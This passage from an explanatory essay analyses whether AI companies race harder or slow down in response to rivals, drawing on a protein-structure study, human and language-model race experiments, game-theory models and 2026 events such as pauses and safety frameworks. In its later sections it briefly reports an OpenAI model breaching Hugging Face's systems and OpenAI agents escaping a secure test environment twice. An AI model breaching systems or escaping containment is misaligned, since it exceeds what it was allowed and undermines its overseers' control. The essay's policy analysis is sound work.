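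Later teams repaired most of the damage to protein structures, but a better version took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which costs roughly $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such improvements since the archive opened in 1971. At $120,000 each, the total would be about $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

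The estimates vary mainly because it is hard to tell which repeats were due to racing. The lowest counts only the 18,963 repeats that fully made up for the poor quality of the original, and the highest counts all 54,816. Some scientists surely had other reasons to study a protein again, so the lower estimates seem more believable. But none of the estimates includes the cost of delays to work that needed a better structure, such as designing drugs.

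These results make it plausible that a new entrant would lead existing AI companies to rush and do somewhat worse work. But they concern the effect of possibly having any rival, and a frontier AI company already has several. The harm in these results could also be repaired. An AI company can often fix a chatbot that gives bad advice, but nobody could repair a catastrophe by redoing the work.

The entry of new teams may also have weakened a custom that protected careful work. In the early days of structural biology, a team that had crystallised a protein could usually expect others not to work on that protein while the team solved its structure. Scientists found this custom too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. A new AI company, even one no faster than the incumbents, could likewise make them less careful by upsetting an understanding that a few companies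 had kept.

### People in a simulated AI race

Structural biologists rarely see what their rivals are doing, whereas AI companies can at least observe each other's releases. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants run imaginary companies that could see each other's past choices. In each round, both players chose at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. A player also earned points in each round:

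| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A company that lost the race faced no risk of a setback and kept its points from the rounds.

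The prize gave players a strong reason to edge ahead of a careful rival. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 7 points at that risk level, 27 at 60 percent, and 61 at 10 percent, which is slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

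Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before the experiment, and the data didn't support them. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. (The researchers added the 10 percent group later.) People who had taken bigger risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent.

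Falling behind seemed to matter too, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for players' first-round choices, and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

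The link with the rival's last choice is consistent with safety choices being strategic complements. But Fernández Domingos and Han found it after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating it as causal, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Another experiment would have to confirm the link.

Unsafe development in this game was both faster and riskier, so the data can't show whether players were reacting to a rival's speed or to its lack of care. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment didn't test whether an additional rival makes people less careful. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players might behave differently if a rival's carelessness could destroy their own winnings.

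### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates were 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

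The best predictor of a player's next choice also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last choice. For GPT-5-nano, it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models, it was the maximum risk.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which comes closer to a test of entry. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding players had no steady effect. Even a steady effect would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs and instruction length changed with the number of players.

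The models may not have followed the game very well. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Choices also depended heavily on wording. Among the models tested, describing a company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

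These results could matter if companies begin to let AI models decide how much testing to do. They provide little evidence about how the companies' human leaders behave.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies publish safety frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will use. If one company adopts a framework because its rivals have, their commitments are strategic complements. But companies can adopt similar frameworks for other reasons.

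OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that its approach draws on a proposal for "Responsible Scaling Policies" from METR, which tests AI models and is not a competitor. The document also lists technical standards and laws among its influences. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and presented it as an explanation of how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. A law that covers every large developer can make their frameworks alike even if the developers ignore one another.

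A framework can also allow a company to become less careful when a rival does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For the more serious "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

When OpenAI updated these rules in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

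Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and another incumbent at 70, and an entrant released a dangerous system with a score of 20. If the other conditions were met, OpenAI could lower its score to anything above 20, and so could the other incumbent if it had the same clause. A single entrant could therefore loosen the rules for both incumbents. They couldn't use the clause to push each other below 20, though, because each has to stay above the rival that prompted the change.

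The condition about overall risk may give less protection than it seems. Once one dangerous system is available to everyone, a second may add little to the total risk. In the earlier table, for example, extra care by an incumbent reduces the risk of disaster by 9 points if its rival is careful but by only 5 if its rival is careless. Several companies could each conclude that their own adjustment made little difference, even if the adjustments together made a large difference. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the condition was met. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

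The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's careless release, but doesn't commit the company to tightening them after a rival adopts better safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The critics have a point, since the clause makes an entrant's carelessness an accepted reason for an incumbent to do less safety work. But a company without such a clause might also do less under competitive pressure, and it wouldn't have promised to tell anyone. Whether companies cut safety work in practice matters more than the clause.

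There is only indirect evidence on whether faster rivals lead to less safety work. The Decoder noted that OpenAI updated its framework shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Google had similarly shortened some of its reviews after ChatGPT. Pressure from rivals could explain the shorter reviews. But OpenAI's new framework relied on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, and automation can shorten a review without making it less thorough.

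OpenAI acted more cautiously in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause about rivals may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

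OpenAI paused a major training run even though it had strong competitors. The immediate reason was the danger of its own models, not a rival's actions. If a new company had entered the race that month, OpenAI might have appeared to slow down and become more careful in response.

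## Whether rivals also match a slowdown

If AI companies' speeds are strategic complements, then when one company slows down, the others should too. In the worked example with a slope of 0.5, two incumbents settle at a speed of 20 each. If one commits to a speed of 10, the other's best speed falls to 15, and their combined speed falls from 40 to 25. With a slope of −0.5, both start at 6.67. If one halves its speed to 3.33, the other speeds up to 8.33, which offsets half of the cut.

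A ceiling on speed can hide this reaction. Suppose the slope is 0.5 but neither company can go faster than 15. Both go at 15, although each would choose 17.5 if it could. One of them can then slow to 10 before the other has a reason to slow down. A small slowdown by one company may therefore have no effect on a rival that is already working as fast as it can.

### A promise that rivals believe

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies rush more when more of them share the same resources, but if one company can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, this can leave every company better off, because a catastrophe would hurt them all no matter who caused it. The economists conclude only that such commitments help "in some environments".

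The commitment matters because the cautious company will be tempted to break its promise. In the example with no ceiling, the company promised to go at 10, but with its rival at 15, it would do best at 17.5. A rival that expects it to break the promise will stay at 20.

Rivals also have to be able to check that a company has slowed down, and they can't see a model it decided not to train. The company could make its promise to slow down more believable by ordering fewer chips, as in the "puppy dog" strategy, or by letting outsiders inspect its research.

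Even a promise that everybody believes may achieve little if only one company makes it. In Gan's main case, three companies each accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger by at least 8.3 percent. If one company slows so much that it has almost no chance of winning the prize, the other two still compete with each other, and Gan's formula lowers their threshold only to 7.5 percent. A rule that bound all three would lower it to 0.25 percent, because none could gain on the others by hurrying.

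With the common rule, the period Gan models lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent. If the rule can delay the companies by at most a year, the probability falls only to 47 percent. In this model, the companies wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to follow the rule, because each would gain by speeding up again.

One company's restraint can even make the others more eager to hurry. With four companies and the same prize, the hurdle for the remaining three rises from 10.6 to 11.0 percent when one drops out of contention. They don't speed up, but only because they are already at the maximum speed the model allows.

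### A cautious entrant

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed can lead private companies to be more careful. Switzerland is pursuing something similar, according to UChicago Harris. But a public project also adds a competitor, so it helps only if its caution reduces competitive pressure by more than its entry increases it.

The Armstrong model can be used to compare the two effects. Take two teams with µ = e = 1, neither of which knows any team's capability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.50. Now a third team enters and commits to complete safety, whatever the others do:

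| Third team | Incumbents' safety | Third team's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | 50% |
| Ordinary rival | 0.33 | 33% | 67% |
| Cautious, but incumbents would hate to lose to it | 0.48 | 4% | 50% |
| Cautious, and incumbents wouldn't mind losing to it | 0.68 | 10% | 29% |

A cautious entrant does much less harm than an ordinary one. But if the incumbents would hate to lose to it, they take slightly less care than before it arrived, and the total risk barely changes. They become more careful only if they would be content for it to win, because they then lose less when their precautions let it overtake them.

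A public project that shared its technology widely might earn that kind of trust from companies in its own country. A private company would find this harder, and a foreign government harder still. The project would also need some chance of winning. If it took chips that incumbents would otherwise have used, it could slow them down without earning anyone's trust.

Anthropic is probably the closest real example of a cautious entrant. It held back its first Claude model in 2022, but according to people who spoke to Reuters, rumours about the model led OpenAI to hurry. Anthropic's caution was unlikely to reassure a rival that expected it to release a product soon.

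### Keeping pace with safety

A company could also slow down because it expects its rival to do the same later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, firms could only decide when to stop for good.

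The model also has a *safety threshold*, which could represent the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate is positive and may grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. A leader that pauses above the threshold therefore still risks disaster until the threshold catches up.

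A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Research has no direct cost.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the *racing* strategy always goes at full speed. A firm that follows the *pacing* strategy adjusts to its position:

- If it is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up.
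- If it is ahead, it may continue to some distance above the threshold, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. If waiting would cost too much, it races.
- If the two are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance at speed g. If they are already above the threshold, they pause, unless they are so far above it that waiting isn't worthwhile.

### An example with two firms

The numbers in Fudenberg and Koh's example are easier to follow if one unit of time is ten years. A year of full-speed progress then raises a firm's profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. The threshold rises half as fast as a firm progresses at full speed, and firms discount future money at 30 percent a year. For simplicity, suppose the chance of disaster is a constant 9 percent a year whenever the leader is above the threshold.

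If both firms start at the threshold and race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster happens. Measured in years of current profit, this is worth

1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45

If both go at half speed, their profits grow by only 5 percent a year but there is no risk. That is worth

1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4.00

Both firms would therefore prefer to slow down together, but whether they do depends on what each expects from the other. Going at half speed costs a leader 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, but only 5 if its rival also goes at half speed, because the rival then takes less of its business. Slowing down avoids a risk worth 9 points, so it is worthwhile only if the rival does the same.

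This gives three ranges of risk:

| Chance of disaster above the threshold | Strategies that can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, where α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. Below the lower cutoff, either firm would break an agreement to pace even if its rival kept to it. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows.

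Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less speed by waiting for it. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would be 2 and 4 percent. Of the two strategies, only pacing could then be an equilibrium at the example's 9 percent risk.

### Why the follower keeps racing

Now suppose one firm is at the threshold and its rival is a year of full-speed work behind. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up after two years. The leader's payoff depends on what the rival does next:

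| Leader's choice | What the rival does | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | Keeps racing | 3.45 |
| Slow to half speed | Catches up, then slows too | 3.70 |
| Slow to half speed | Catches up, then keeps racing | 3.40 |

In the last row, the leader goes back to full speed once its rival has caught up. It has avoided risk for two years but lost its lead, so it would have done better to keep racing.

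The follower has no reason to slow down while it is behind. The danger depends only on the leader's technology, so the follower can increase its profits without adding any risk. Closing the gap also makes the leader more willing to wait. A leader that keeps racing never loses its lead, because its rival can't go faster than full speed. In this example, a leader more than about 2.9 years ahead would rather race forever than let its rival catch up.

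When an incumbent slows down, an entrant that is behind may therefore continue at full speed even if it intends to slow down later. Until it does, outsiders can't tell it apart from an entrant that never intends to slow down.

The assumption that a follower adds no danger is weak. Stafford and colleagues describe laggards that could cause a disaster by using technology they don't understand well. If that is true of AI, an incumbent is still at risk while it waits for a careless entrant to catch up.

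The firms also have to agree about the danger. A firm that puts the chance of disaster at 3 percent a year will race whatever its rival does, even if the rival puts it at 9 percent. Karnofsky points out that many AI developers don't believe in the risks, which is therefore a serious problem for pacing. Nobody can say exactly where the safety threshold is, although the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know.

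### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies often haven't released their best models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly returns to full speed can build a lead before its rival finds out. With a delay of one year and the threshold rising at half speed, the firm gains half a year of full-speed work, which the rival can never make up.

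Whether this makes pacing unsustainable depends on the risk of disaster. With a 6 percent chance of disaster a year, the firms in the example can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about ten and a half months. At 9 percent, they can sustain it with a delay of up to six years, because a firm that cheats also endangers its own profits. At 10 percent or more, they can sustain it however long the delay is.

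Firms can therefore benefit from letting others see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company and track its research. METR could do this job.

Better monitoring doesn't guarantee that firms will slow down. Even with no secrecy, both firms racing remains an equilibrium at 6 and 9 percent, so each would still need a reason to expect the other to hold back.

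### What AI leaders said in 2026

In January, Hassabis and Amodei discussed pausing AI development if all other developers did so too. In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. It also wanted a way to verify that everyone had stopped. The company warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", according to Olson and Schechner of the *Wall Street Journal*.

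A company that promises to stop if everyone else stops doesn't have to change anything until everyone else agrees. Both companies that want a slower race and companies that expect never to have to keep the promise would therefore make it.

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, one of the newer entrants. Schulman hoped the letter would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Common knowledge could help if AI companies are in the range where both racing and pacing are possible, because in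 that range each would slow down if it expected the others to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research considerably and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

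Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Embedded evaluators don't slow its research, but they would help others check whether it kept a later promise to slow down. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

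Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call within days (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), as did Hassabis. On September 29, the three leading developers, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties or speed limit, so in his model it doesn't slow the race.

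The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work, but the companies in Gan's model respond by racing harder. If each had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, it would raise the share it puts into capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting Amodei decide the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Other critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

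In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits alone lets its rival catch up. If a law instead slowed every company by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead and an entrant would take longer to catch up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law in November that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and pace development at the frontier. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

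Amodei also described how a careful company can influence its rivals without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an argument that safety practices are strategic complements, but the only evidence is Amodei's own account. A practice that attracts staff may be easier to copy than one that delays a model. Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

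### Slowdowns that happened

At least two companies slowed down in 2026. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August and moved resources into safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and then resumed part of the work, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect later ones.

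Liu also reported that the monitoring OpenAI had added uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that keeps running this monitoring will be slower than it otherwise would have been, even after the pause ends.

Some commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or a way to explain a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders, including rivals, can't easily tell whether they were right. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents escaped from a secure test environment for a second time.

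Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its safeguards against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, into safety and security work.

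Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the closest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. The delay is much stronger evidence of a slowdown than an essay, because it affects when a company trains its next model as well as when it releases a finished one. But Anthropic set the delay itself and could change its mind.

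Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model to help develop later models for 14 days after training it. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) pointed out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference may show how much longer Anthropic is willing to wait when its rivals have to wait too. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the announcement, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading.

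None of these slowdowns was clearly a response to a rival slowing down. OpenAI stopped because of what its own models had done. Anthropic announced its delay about three months after OpenAI's first pause, but said it wanted time to protect its next model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. OpenAI's accident may still have influenced the decision, since Amodei had urged every company to act as though the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If that is why Anthropic slowed down, it was reacting to news about the danger and would have had the same reason to slow down even if OpenAI had not paused.

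Google is a better test of whether companies match a slowdown, because Hassabis supported Amodei's September call. Over the next two months, Google released its four Gemini 4 models. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Kavukcuoglu attributed some of Google's recent gains to AI that helps build its successors. Hassabis's support didn't lead to a visible slowdown in releases. But Google must have begun training those models before the call, and it was still behind the leaders in October, so it could have been planning to slow down after catching up.

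Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic by December 1. It was too early to know whether any rival would match the delay itself. The models that rivals release that winter can't show whether they did, because most of the work on them came before the announcement. The start dates of OpenAI's and Google's next large training runs, compared with what they had planned in November, would be better evidence.
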